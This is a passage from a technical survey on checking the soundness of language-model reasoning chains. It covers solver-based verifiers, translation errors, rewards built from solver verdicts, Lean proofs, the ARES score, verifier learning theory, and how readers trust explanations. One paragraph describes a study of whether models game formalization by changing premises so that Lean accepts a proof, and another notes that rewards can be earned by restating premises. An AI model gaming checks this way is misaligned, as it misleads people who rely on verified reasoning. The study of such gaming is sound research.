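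A few explanations had become valid only by repeating the premise or the hypothesis. The reviewers found none of these in e-SNLI and more in WorldTree, which has the longest explanations. They checked only whether each explanation was true and whether it was trivial, so a mistranslated explanation could have passed both checks.

### Charlie's benefits

In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) check chains of thought written by models. Their system, VeriCoT, translates one step at a time into formal logic and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the premises and steps accepted so far entail the new step, contradict it or leave it undetermined.

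When a step is undetermined, VeriCoT uses a language model to search for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense. The step passes if the premise is consistent with the established statements and, together with them, entails the step. Otherwise, VeriCoT reports the step as ungrounded.

In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The chain has four steps.

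| Step | Before adding a premise | Supplied premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | Undetermined | The same statement, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | Undetermined | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | Undetermined | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, from the source document |
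| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Entailed | None |

The second step passes because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third passes because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. If the last step had been that Charlie does not qualify, it would have contradicted the established statements.

Feng and colleagues also say that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise about age. In their formalization, however, the claim is undetermined, because the premise sets only an upper limit of 18 and an age of 15 is within that limit. To refute the claim, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18. The difference matters because VeriCoT rejects a contradicted step immediately but looks for a premise to support an undetermined one.

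Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (problems with artificial facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (tax law). All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Passed without supplied premises | Right answers, passed chains | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, failed chains |
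|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 3.3 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 2.9 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 0.6 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 79 |

Passing is a good sign that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but it means very little on BioASQ, where 80 percent of the chains that failed also had right answers. Fewer than 90 chains passed on BioASQ and fewer than 60 on SARA, so chance could explain the differences in accuracy between passing and failing chains on both datasets. The comparison uses final answers rather than human labels for the steps, so it does not show how many of the passing chains were sound.

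### Do supplied premises expose assumptions or rescue bad steps?

When VeriCoT supplied no premises, almost no chains passed, even on ProofWriter, where the text of each problem contains all the necessary facts and rules. Z3 works only with formulas, so it cannot use a rule in the text until the model translates it into the same vocabulary as the step that relies on it. On ProofWriter, much of what VeriCoT supplies is probably translations of facts and rules already in the text, which do not let unsound chains pass.

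Supplied premises can also reveal a problem that a reader would miss. One BioASQ question asks whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of channel in cell membranes, can be used for drug delivery. In its chain of thought, the model stated that these channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons and concluded that large therapeutic molecules can pass too. VeriCoT added the premise that these large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found a contradiction. An expert can use this result to see which statements to check, but it does not establish which one is wrong, because one premise taken from the source treats the delivery of such molecules through gap junctions, which these channels help form, as evidence in favor.

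VeriCoT's logical conditions allow a premise to support any step that has not already been contradicted. They require only that the premise be consistent with the established statements and sufficient for the step, and the step's own claim meets both conditions. In Charlie's case, the first supplied premise is the claim itself. This is harmless if the question says that Bob is his parent. However, a shorter version of the example in the same paper says only that Charlie lives with Bob, and there the premise would turn an ungrounded claim into an established fact.

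VeriCoT guards against this with an optional check in which a language model judges whether the source text supports each premise taken from a document and whether each commonsense premise is acceptable. On SARA, it rated 93.5 percent of the document premises as supported and 83.9 percent of the commonsense premises as acceptable. At that rate, a chain that needed three commonsense premises would have all three acceptable only about 59 percent of the time, assuming the premises were independent. Across the three datasets, the judge also rated about a fifth of the commonsense premises as unnecessary. These ratings come from a language model, so the shared-error problem applies to them too.

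Feng and colleagues also returned VeriCoT's findings to the model and had it revise the chains that failed. Without the optional premise check, the pass rate rose from 45.2 to 60.1 percent on ProofWriter, from 25.3 to 33.4 percent on BioASQ and from 15.2 to 25.2 percent on SARA. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 75.8 to 74.1 percent on ProofWriter and rising by about one point on the other two.

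Some of these revisions only removed an unnecessary remark. One SARA chain failed because it mentioned that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT could not express as a formula, and deleting the sentence fixed the problem. In a ProofWriter chain, the model inferred that a tiger visits a mouse and gave as one reason that no other animal eats anything. The text says that a rabbit eats a dog, so this claim was false as VeriCoT formalized it, but the inference did not depend on it. Removing the claim improved the explanation without changing the answer.

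Supplying premises therefore has both effects, which the pass rate does not distinguish. A pass means that the formulas follow if the reader accepts the listed premises. Those premises are easy to accept in the Charlie example, but the one supplied for the Grand Canyon explanation could restate the answer, and only someone who read the list would notice.

### Checking each step during generation

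VeriCoT checks a chain after the model has finished it, when an early error may already have affected everything that follows. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, instead check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to state the premises it is using, any unstated assumptions, such as that a father is a parent, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas, and Z3 tests them. The step then receives a score:

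score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises are consistent, come from the problem or acceptable common sense, and do not come from the statement the model is trying to prove. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion. It is 0 if they entail the opposite or if the translation keeps failing, and an undecided step gets partial credit.

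If the score is below 0.8, or if the chain's average would fall below 0.5, LogicTrack discards the step and has the model write another, with a short description of what went wrong. After two failed attempts, it keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so a finished chain can still contain steps that failed the check.

Hu and colleagues give undecided steps partial credit because a correct inference may be too difficult for the solver. But ordinary invalid steps are usually undecided too. The premises of the Vatican argument, for example, entail neither that John Paul II is a pope nor that he isn't. Under LogicTrack's rule, this argument would earn the same partial credit as a valid one that Z3 could not decide.

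Across eight datasets, LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 70.7 to 78.5 percent, while the other six models gained between 0.2 and 4.3 points. GPT-4o-mini also translated the steps and judged the premises for every model, which may have contributed to its larger gain. On e-SNLI, its accuracy rose from 86 to 100 percent, while no other model exceeded 69 percent with or without LogicTrack.

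The share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that were correct and had every step verified rose from 21.5 to 46.6 percent. An increase was expected because the same kind of check both selected the steps and measured the result. On the tax questions, Hu and colleagues also tested a version that scored only fidelity and left out Z3's check of whether the conclusion follows. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still rose by 10.7 points, compared with 12.9 for the full system. Most of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from checking the premises, or from having more attempts, rather than from testing entailment.

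### Unverified does not mean invalid

A low verification rate can be misleading. In one of LogicTrack's baseline results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote ordinary chains of thought without backtracking and answered 99 percent of ProntoQA questions correctly, although 64.29 percent of its steps were unverified.

When Saparov and He tested GPT-3 on fictional five-step questions from ProntoQA, only 5.9 percent of its steps were invalid. Gemini is much newer and answers nearly every question correctly, so it is unlikely to be ten times worse at the same kind of inference. The translation is the more likely source of most failures. Saparov and He could use a simple parser, but GPT-4o-mini had to translate Gemini's freer prose.

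With LogicTrack, Gemini's unverified share fell to 46.69 percent, and its accuracy stayed at 99 percent. The unverified share rose on three of the other datasets, including the tax questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered the QASC questions without giving any steps, so its unverified share was counted as 100 percent, although 87.67 percent of its answers were right.

A rejected step may also be valid but unhelpful. Hu and colleagues trained some models to backtrack without a solver, using LogicTrack's records of errors and corrections. One of these models had to show that Sally is not bitter. It first concluded that she is not opaque, since she is a "yumpus" and no yumpus is opaque. This follows from the premises, but the model abandoned it and started again with a step that led toward the answer. Saparov and He found that failed proofs often begin with such detours, so backtracking may have been sensible,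 but it does not show that the abandoned step was invalid.

### How translations fail

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied both the translations and the verdicts. They collected 10,830 chains of thought from ten models on 1,083 problems from ProofWriter, FOLIO and a harder version of ProntoQA. In their system, MATP, GPT-4o translates the premises, steps and proposed conclusion together, and the theorem prover Vampire then labels each step true, false or unknown.

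MATP tests every step against the problem's original premises rather than the steps before it, so an error carried over from an earlier step still counts as an error. But a step passes if it follows from those premises, even if the model gave a bad reason for it.

To check whether a chain as a whole supports its answer, MATP collects the steps it has labeled true and tests whether they prove or disprove the conclusion. This can identify answers that were right by luck. For instance, GPT-3.5 was asked whether Fiona is not big, argued that Anne is big, and still gave the right answer. As described, however, the test would also pass a chain that simply states the right conclusion as one of its steps. That step follows from the original premises, so it is collected with the other true steps and then entails itself.

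Zheng, Li and colleagues labeled the steps of 600 chains by hand and compared MATP with two language models prompted to do the same job. The table gives macro-F1 scores over the three labels.

| Judge | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

MATP's lead is large, but it had the advantage of checking its translations against the correct answer. Whenever the formulas give a different answer, it translates the problem again, up to a limit of three attempts. A user with a new question doesn't have the correct answer. The prompted models also lost points for confusing "false" with "unknown", a distinction that matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a step follows.

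Even with this help, MATP could not process 31.92 percent of the chains for FOLIO, whose sentences resemble everyday English, compared with about 1 percent for each of the artificial datasets. For FOLIO, 96 percent of the translations ran without a syntax error, but only 71 percent of those gave the correct answer for the conclusion. Most of the failures were therefore translations that ran but had the wrong meaning. Some came from errors in FOLIO's labels, as in the audits of human-written proofs.

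A translation error can make a good step fail. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "a pet dog is a type of pet". MATP translated this as

∀x (Dog(x) → Pet(x)),

which says that every dog is a pet. The premises do not support that, so the step received the label "unknown". The correct translation is

∀x (Pet(x) ∧ Dog(x) → Pet(x)),

which says that everything that is both a pet and a dog is a pet, and this is true in every possible situation.

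A translation error can also let an invalid step pass. In a ProntoQA problem, GPT-4o translated a sentence of the form "Alex is a gorpus, a sterpus or a numpus" with "and" in place of "or". The formula implies that Alex is a sterpus, but the English sentence does not, so an invalid step to that conclusion would have passed.

In other cases, GPT-4o left out the fact that the performers of a song were a boy band, or broke the connection between two sentences by using two different predicates for "referee observer". Showing it the failed translation before a new attempt did not help. When it translated DeepSeek-R1's answers to 355 FOLIO problems, there were 119 failures with this feedback and 111 without it. Unlike a syntax error, a formula with the wrong meaning does not produce a message about what to fix.

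### Solver verdicts as training rewards

Some researchers use solvers to reward sound steps during training, because rewarding only the final answer can reinforce unsound ones. In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) score reasoning chains with the theorem prover Isabelle and train models on the best ones. A language model first adds each step's unstated assumptions, such as that "Dad" and "Father" mean the same thing. Otherwise, the two words would become unrelated predicates.

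Half of a chain's score depends on whether the final answer is right. The other half is averaged over the steps and depends on how closely each step's premises match the given text and whether its inference is valid. The validity score is 1 if Isabelle accepts the step and 0 if Isabelle rejects it. If the formulas have syntax errors, the validity score is the average probability that the model assigned to the words of the inference, which measures the model's confidence rather than validity.

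This scoring can reward an invalid step more when it cannot be translated. Suppose two invalid steps both quote their premises perfectly. One translates cleanly and fails the check, so it scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The other cannot be translated, but the model wrote it with an average probability of 0.95, so it scores (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975, nearly twice as much.

In a sample of 300 rejected responses, Xu and colleagues found some inferences that were invalid and others that seemed valid but depended on an unstated assumption. For some of the responses, they had the model keep adjusting its added assumptions until Isabelle accepted the step or the process reached a limit. As with VeriCoT, this can either complete a reasonable argument or get a poor one accepted.

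Training on these chains raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on eight datasets from 60.4 to 71.4 percent. It reached 66.0 percent when a process reward model selected the chains and 60.2 percent when GPT-4o did, which is some evidence that the formal check helps. However, Hu and colleagues measured an average of only 43.4 percent for the released model on a partly different set of benchmarks. On e-SNLI, it scored 1.6 percent in their test and 62.1 percent in Xu and colleagues' test. The 1.6 percent score is so far below chance that it suggests the model's answers did not fit the expected format, so Hu and colleagues' comparison of this model with their own system is not very informative.

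Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, tried having 7-billion-parameter models write complete proofs for Lean, a language and proof checker that mathematicians use. Few ran, and those that did often had little to do with the accompanying text. The researchers therefore had the model write only each step's conclusion as a formula, along with the earlier statements it depends on, and left the proof to automatic tools in Lean or to solvers such as Z3.

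Chen, Zhou and Zhang give a reward of 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but at least one step fails, and 0.1 if only the format is right. A good step with a bad formula gets the same penalty as a bad step. They also point out that a chain can earn the full reward without being sound, because the formulas may not cover everything in the text, so they used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to estimate soundness.

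A model could also earn rewards by repeating a premise, which is always a valid step. To prevent this, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) rewards only steps that are valid, consistent with the reasoning so far and not already implied by earlier deductions. On a set of logic puzzles, this raised accuracy by up to 15.43 points over the best method that rewarded only the final answer. *Logic-Verified GRPO* gives a small model partial credit for each step that Z3 accepts. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points with or without this credit, and the main benefit of the credit was that the model's confidence matched its accuracy better.

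All these systems work best on puzzles and other problems with explicit rules, where a formula can capture nearly everything that matters in a sentence. This is seldom true of medical or legal explanations.

### Proofs written in a formal language

Most of the translation problem disappears when the proof is already in a formal language. Scott Aaronson's "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) discusses the AI-generated proof of a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Lean has verified the proof, and human experts have also worked through and understood it.

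Lean checks every inference in such a proof, so no one has to verify at each step that a formula captures the meaning of an English sentence. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem, including its definitions, matches the conjecture. This is demanding, but they only have to check one statement rather than the whole argument.

Every sentence of a free-text explanation needs this kind of check. On FOLIO, MATP's translations of individual premises scored 88.3 percent for logical equivalence with the reference formulas. If each sentence independently had an 88.3 percent chance of being translated correctly, a ten-sentence explanation would be translated without error only about 29 percent of the time. Some errors would not change the verdict, but the user would not know which.

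Several projects apply Lean to mathematical explanations written in ordinary language. *Safe* (2025), unrelated to Kwon and colleagues' system of the same name, waits until a solution is complete, then has a language model translate the claim in each step into Lean so that a formal proof can support it. In *Magenta* (2026), a language model judges whether a Lean statement matches the original question and the proposed answer, with no missing or extra assumptions. The model is instructed to accept a faithful translation even if the answer is wrong, which keeps it from correcting the mathematics while it checks the translation.

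*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examines whether a model that can't find a valid proof might change the premises to get one. Its prompts have a model translate a problem into Lean and try to prove a prescribed answer, and one version adds that a literal translation may not be enough. Lean would accept a proof from altered premises, because it checks the proof only against the formulas it receives and not against the original problem.

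An explanation may be unsound even if its Lean translation states the claim faithfully and proves it correctly. If a model replaces a faulty argument with a good one while translating it, Lean verifies the theorem but not the argument that the reader sees. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) therefore checks separately whether the Lean statement expresses the same proposition as the text and whether the Lean proof follows the same logical steps.

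Checking steps one by one can also miss what a proof leaves out. For *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 natural-language proofs from user studies. They judged 56 fully correct and found at least one wrong step in 57. The other 24 were incomplete, although every step in them was correct.

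## What can be proved about checking a chain of steps

A longer explanation has more chances to contain a bad step. If ten steps are independent and each is correct with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Calculations like this follow from assumptions rather than experiments, so their usefulness depends on how realistic the assumptions are.

### How errors accumulate

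Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to find how many steps a model can write before its chance of having made no mistake falls to s. If each step is right with probability p, the number of steps is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, this gives 14 steps when p is 0.95, 69 when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues showed with a simple task that accuracy does not stay constant. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added the number to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3-32B was nearly always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Accuracy fell partly because the text grew longer.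 It fell further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, so the models were also more likely to err after seeing their own errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models trained to think before answering.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the model recognized repeated codes less accurately as the task went on, but it kept a count without error unless extra text interrupted it.

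Steps that rest on the same false belief tend to be wrong together, so their errors are not independent. Depending on how the errors are related, the chance that all ten steps in the example are right could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent.

A more general formula avoids the problem. Let h₁ be the probability that the first step is wrong, and let each later h be the probability that a step is wrong given that all the earlier ones were right. Then

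P(no errors) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

If h rises steadily from 1 percent at the first step to 10 percent at the tenth, the chance of a fully correct chain is about 57 percent. The formula also shows that a model's tendency to repeat its own errors cannot change this chance, because the repetition begins only after the first error. It does affect how many bad steps an unsound chain contains.

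### Hard soundness and the ARES score

A verifier has to decide what to do with the steps that follow an error. The ARES method of You and colleagues starts from a strict definition. Let a chain have base claims C₁ to Cₙ, from the problem, and m derived claims, from the model. An entailment model E gives the probability that a set of premises entails a claim. The chain is "hard-sound" if, for every k from 1 to m,

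E((C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₖ₋₁), Cₙ₊ₖ) = 1.

Under this definition, every derived claim must follow with certainty from everything before it. An entailment model might give a probability of 0.85 that Sarah is going for an evening run, given that she has put on running shoes and is stretching by the sidewalk at sunset. That one step would make the whole chain fail. The definition also doesn't distinguish a chain with one doubtful step from a chain that is wrong throughout.

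ARES replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score for each derived claim. It keeps an earlier claim as a premise only as often as the other retained claims support it:

1. Start a set of premises by including each base claim with a chosen probability, usually close to 1.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the set entails the next derived claim, and record the answer.
3. Add the claim to the set with that probability. Otherwise leave it out.
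4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole process many times and average the recorded answers for each claim.

Suppose that the first derived claim is the miscopied equation from the algebra chain, x/(3x − 7) = 3/5, and that the entailment model gives it a probability of 0.2. The second is 5x = 9x − 21, which follows from the miscopied equation by correct algebra. Suppose that the model gives the second claim 0.95 when the premises include the miscopied equation and 0.1 when they don't. Its score is

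0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27.

A check that treats all the earlier text as correct would give the second claim 0.95. ARES would also give it 0.95 if the base claims supported it just as well without the miscopied equation. An early error therefore lowers the scores only of claims that depend on it.

In general, let α record which earlier claims are in the set, with 1 for each included claim and 0 for each excluded one. The score of the k-th derived claim is

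τₖ = Σ Pr[α] × E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ),

where the sum covers every possible α, and C(α) is the corresponding set of premises. If pᵢ is the probability of including base claim i, the probability of a particular selection of base claims is the product of the terms

pᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ).

The paper's Equation 4 has αᵢ as the exponent in both places, which must be a misprint. For a claim with p = 0.95, the printed version would give a "probability" of 0.0475 for including it and 1 for leaving it out. The paper's algorithm samples the claims correctly.

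A claim's score includes the uncertainty about the earlier claims it depends on. If each claim in a chain depends entirely on the one before, and the entailment model gives 0.95 every time, the tenth claim scores only 0.60 even if the reasoning is perfect. Whether it passes depends on the threshold, which You and colleagues set to the value that worked best on labeled examples.

### The sampling theorem

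Calculating the score exactly would require every combination of earlier claims. With 5 base claims and 10 derived ones, the last claim alone has 2^14, or 16,384, combinations. ARES therefore estimates the scores from N random runs. You and colleagues prove that if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimates are within ε of the exact scores.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random values between 0 and 1. It implies that the estimate for one claim is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The probability that at least one of the m estimates is that far off is at most m times this bound, and setting that product equal to δ gives the formula.

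For ten steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 runs. A hundred steps would need only about 415 runs, but reducing ε to 0.01 would raise N for ten steps to about 30,000. In practice, many runs send the entailment model the same query, so ARES can reuse the answers. It needed between 3 and 31 percent of the theoretical number of samples.

The theorem bounds only the sampling error. The entailment model defines the exact score, so if it accepts a false inference, more runs only bring the estimate closer to a wrong score. In the experiments, the entailment model was a general language model that chose one of seven labels, which the researchers converted to numbers, such as 1.0 for "very likely" and 0.8 for "likely". The theorem does not require a claim with a score of 0.8 to be correct 80 percent of the time. You and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration can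 make the scores unreliable and that ARES can only improve on an entailment model that already judges entailment well.

### What ARES achieved

ARES did best on artificial chains in which one error affects everything after it. In ClaimTrees, the base claims are rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". The researchers removed one rule that the chain uses, so every step from that point on counts as unsound. They did the same with recipes in CaptainCookRecipes. If the cilantro is missing from an omelette recipe, chopping it is an unsound step, and so is every later step that depends on it, including serving the omelette.

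The table gives macro-F1 scores, as percentages, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model.

| Dataset | ARES | Trusting all earlier claims | Prompted judge of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 |
| PRMBench | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 |

On ClaimTrees chains with 50 steps, ARES still scored 89, while the other two methods fell below 40. The paper's text describes ARES as the best method on PRMBench, but the table shows it behind the prompted judge by much less than the variation between test runs. On DeltaBench, it was hardly better than trusting all the earlier claims. With the smaller model Qwen3-4B, ARES had the highest average only on ClaimTrees.

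Part of ARES's lead on the artificial chains comes from how the researchers labeled them. In one example, the model uses a nonexistent rule to derive SG and then correctly applies a real rule to get from SG to C6. The second step is valid, so a checker that trusts the earlier text correctly accepts it. ClaimTrees counts it as an error because SG was never established, and ARES follows the same convention. When the researchers inserted errors that no later step relied on, ARES, the prompted judge and the method that trusts all earlier claims scored about equally well.

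ARES is therefore useful for tracing how an error affects later steps in a long argument. It has not been shown to be better at finding the original error. You et al. note that few errors in natural datasets propagate, and that annotators do not always label those that do.

### Guarantees from labeled answers

Another approach bases its guarantee on human labels instead of an entailment model's scores. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a method that draws a graph of which claims depend on which, then removes doubtful claims until the remaining ones should be correct and properly supported. It uses labeled examples to set how strict this filter is. With 99 labeled questions and a target of 90 percent, for example, this kind of method chooses a filter strict enough to leave no bad claims in at least 90 of the 99 answers.

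If new questions come from the same source as the labeled ones, the filtered answers will be free of bad claims at least 90 percent of the time on average. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) proves this without any assumption about the quality of the graph. But an answer with every claim removed also contains no bad claims, so the guarantee is useful only if enough of the explanation remains. On mathematical problems, the 2025 method reached 90 percent while keeping at least 80 percent of the claims. The guarantee does not apply to other kinds of questions, and because it is an average, the success rate on hard questions may be much lower.

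### How many examples a verifier needs

ARES and the filtering method both take the underlying judge as given. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how much data it takes to learn a good one. Their verifier processes a chain one step at a time and outputs "yes" or "no" for each step, with the first "no" marking the first faulty step. Training selects a verifier from a set H. The main assumption is that at least one verifier in H always agrees with the labels.

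The easiest goal is a verifier that is right about most chains from the same source as its training data. If H is finite, it is enough to have

(1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

labeled chains and to choose any candidate that makes no mistakes on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will then be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new chains. The reason is that a candidate with a higher error rate has at most a (1 − ε)^N chance of getting through N examples without a mistake. For a million candidates, with ε and δ both 0.05, 337 labeled chains are enough.

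This guarantee does not hold if the model that writes the chains, called the generator, can try again after a rejection. Its revised steps no longer come from the source that supplied the training data, and each new attempt is another chance to get a bad step accepted. If a verifier accepts 5 percent of bad steps at random, a generator that proposes 20 bad steps in a row will get at least one accepted 64 percent of the time.

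Balcan and colleagues therefore also study verifiers that, on most problems, reject every faulty chain, wherever it comes from. The amount of data needed depends on the number of correct solutions per problem. If each problem has only a few, and the training data includes all of them, the formula above still applies, with N now the number of problems. However, the verifier then rejects any departure from the listed solutions, even a logically valid one. Scoring an explanation by its match to a gold explanation has the same limitation.

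When a problem may have many correct solutions but the training data gives only one, a safe rule is to accept a chain only if every candidate verifier that fits the data accepts it. This rule never accepts a faulty chain, because the perfect verifier is always among those candidates. But it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates, |H|, rather than to its logarithm, before it accepts most correct chains. Balcan and colleagues prove that for some sets of candidates, every method needs that many. In their construction with a million candidates, 250,000 examples are still not enough to reliably find a verifier that accepts half of the correct chains and no faulty ones.

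Some sets of candidates are much easier to learn. Suppose there are n possible rules of inference, and each candidate accepts the chains that use only rules from a particular subset. There are 2ⁿ candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n, because the verifier can collect the rules that appear in correct chains.

### Trading one kind of mistake for another

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that chains come from a fixed source. The chains can arrive in any order, including one chosen to make the verifier fail, and the verifier learns the correct label after each verdict. It makes a soundness mistake when it misses an error and a completeness mistake when it raises a false alarm. A "sound" verifier in this sense never accepts a faulty step, whereas a sound explanation contains no faulty steps.

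If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a verifier that starts with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it, and each mistake may eliminate only one candidate.

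As an extreme example, suppose there are a million possible steps, exactly one of which is faulty, and each candidate rejects a different one. A verifier that must make no soundness mistakes may reject 999,999 correct steps before it identifies the faulty one. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it accepts every step until it has accepted the faulty one, and rejects that step from then on.

Balcan and colleagues define a quantity that gives the smallest total number of mistakes a verifier can guarantee for any permitted number of soundness mistakes. The table shows their upper limit on this quantity for a million candidates.

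| Soundness mistakes allowed | Total mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| Any number | 19 |

A verifier that must never accept a bad step can end up rejecting a very large number of correct ones. Allowing one or two of these soundness mistakes during training prevents most of the wrongful rejections. For some infinite sets of candidates, a verifier that is allowed too few soundness mistakes may keep rejecting correct steps forever.

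### Pairing a verifier with a generator

A verifier can make a weak generator much more reliable. Suppose the generator writes a correct next step with probability at least α whenever the steps so far are correct. Its chance of writing a fully correct chain of L steps may be as low as α^L, or about 0.1 percent for α = 0.5 and L = 10. If a perfect verifier checks each attempt and the generator gets up to 11 independent attempts per step, the chance rises to about 99.5 percent. In the example at the start of this section, a single retry per step would raise the chance from 60 to about 97.5 percent.

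With a learned verifier, the combined system either returns a chain or answers "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove that, if training succeeds, the probability of returning a faulty chain is at most εₛ, the verifier's rate of soundness mistakes when working with that generator. The probability of "I don't know" is at most

(1 − γ) + ε_c + εₛ + δ,

where γ is the share of problems on which the generator is good enough, ε_c is the rate of completeness mistakes, and δ allows for bad luck with the attempts. With γ = 0.9, ε_c = 0.09, εₛ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the system would return a faulty chain at most 1 percent of the time and decline to answer at most 25 percent of the time.

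The result requires that every correct partial chain can be extended to a complete solution. A step must therefore be helpful as well as valid to count as correct. Otherwise, the generator could fill the chain with true but useless deductions, like those in GPT-3's failed proofs. A verifier trained in this way may reject a valid step because it doesn't help reach a solution.

The verifier also has to train on the chains that result from its own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, after which it often proposes a particular bad step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so a verifier trained only on the generator's exchanges with a perfect one would never see that bad step. They prove that such training must leave either a substantial rate of completeness mistakes or a much higher rate of soundness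 mistakes than interactive training does. The generator is artificial, but systems such as LogicTrack and SAFE also have the model try again after a rejection. A high score on a fixed set of labeled chains is therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier will work in such a system.

The assumption of a perfect verifier is harder to satisfy outside mathematics. Annotators often disagreed about REVEAL's logical steps, and no verifier can match contradictory labels. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to handle noisy labels and which of their methods can run efficiently.

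The limit on mistakes is also far too large to be useful for real language models. A verifier with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. If each setting counts as a candidate, the majority rule guarantees only that the verifier makes at most 16 billion mistakes.

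## Whether readers notice unsound explanations

The reader is often the last person to check an explanation, and uses it to decide whether to accept the answer. An unsound explanation can therefore do more harm than no explanation if it makes a wrong answer convincing. Researchers have tested this by changing what participants see and measuring how well they judge answers, how often they accept the model's answer and how confident they feel.

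### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and they were hard to judge because people had written them to fool others. One group saw only the claim. Three other groups also saw Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, or both. A fifth group saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim.

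The table gives the percentage of claims that people judged correctly, depending on whether the verdict in GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was right.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5's verdict was right | GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |

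Across all claims, explanations raised accuracy from 59 to 74 percent. Passages raised it to 73 percent, but people needed two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. But when the verdict was wrong, people who read the explanation did worse than chance.

Whether explanations help on balance therefore depends on how often the model is right. At the rates in the table, readers shown an explanation do better than readers shown only the claim if the model's verdict is right more than about 35 percent of the time, but they do better than readers shown the passages only if it is right more than about 70 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right on 78 percent of the claims.

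When people resisted a wrong verdict, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7 percent). For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

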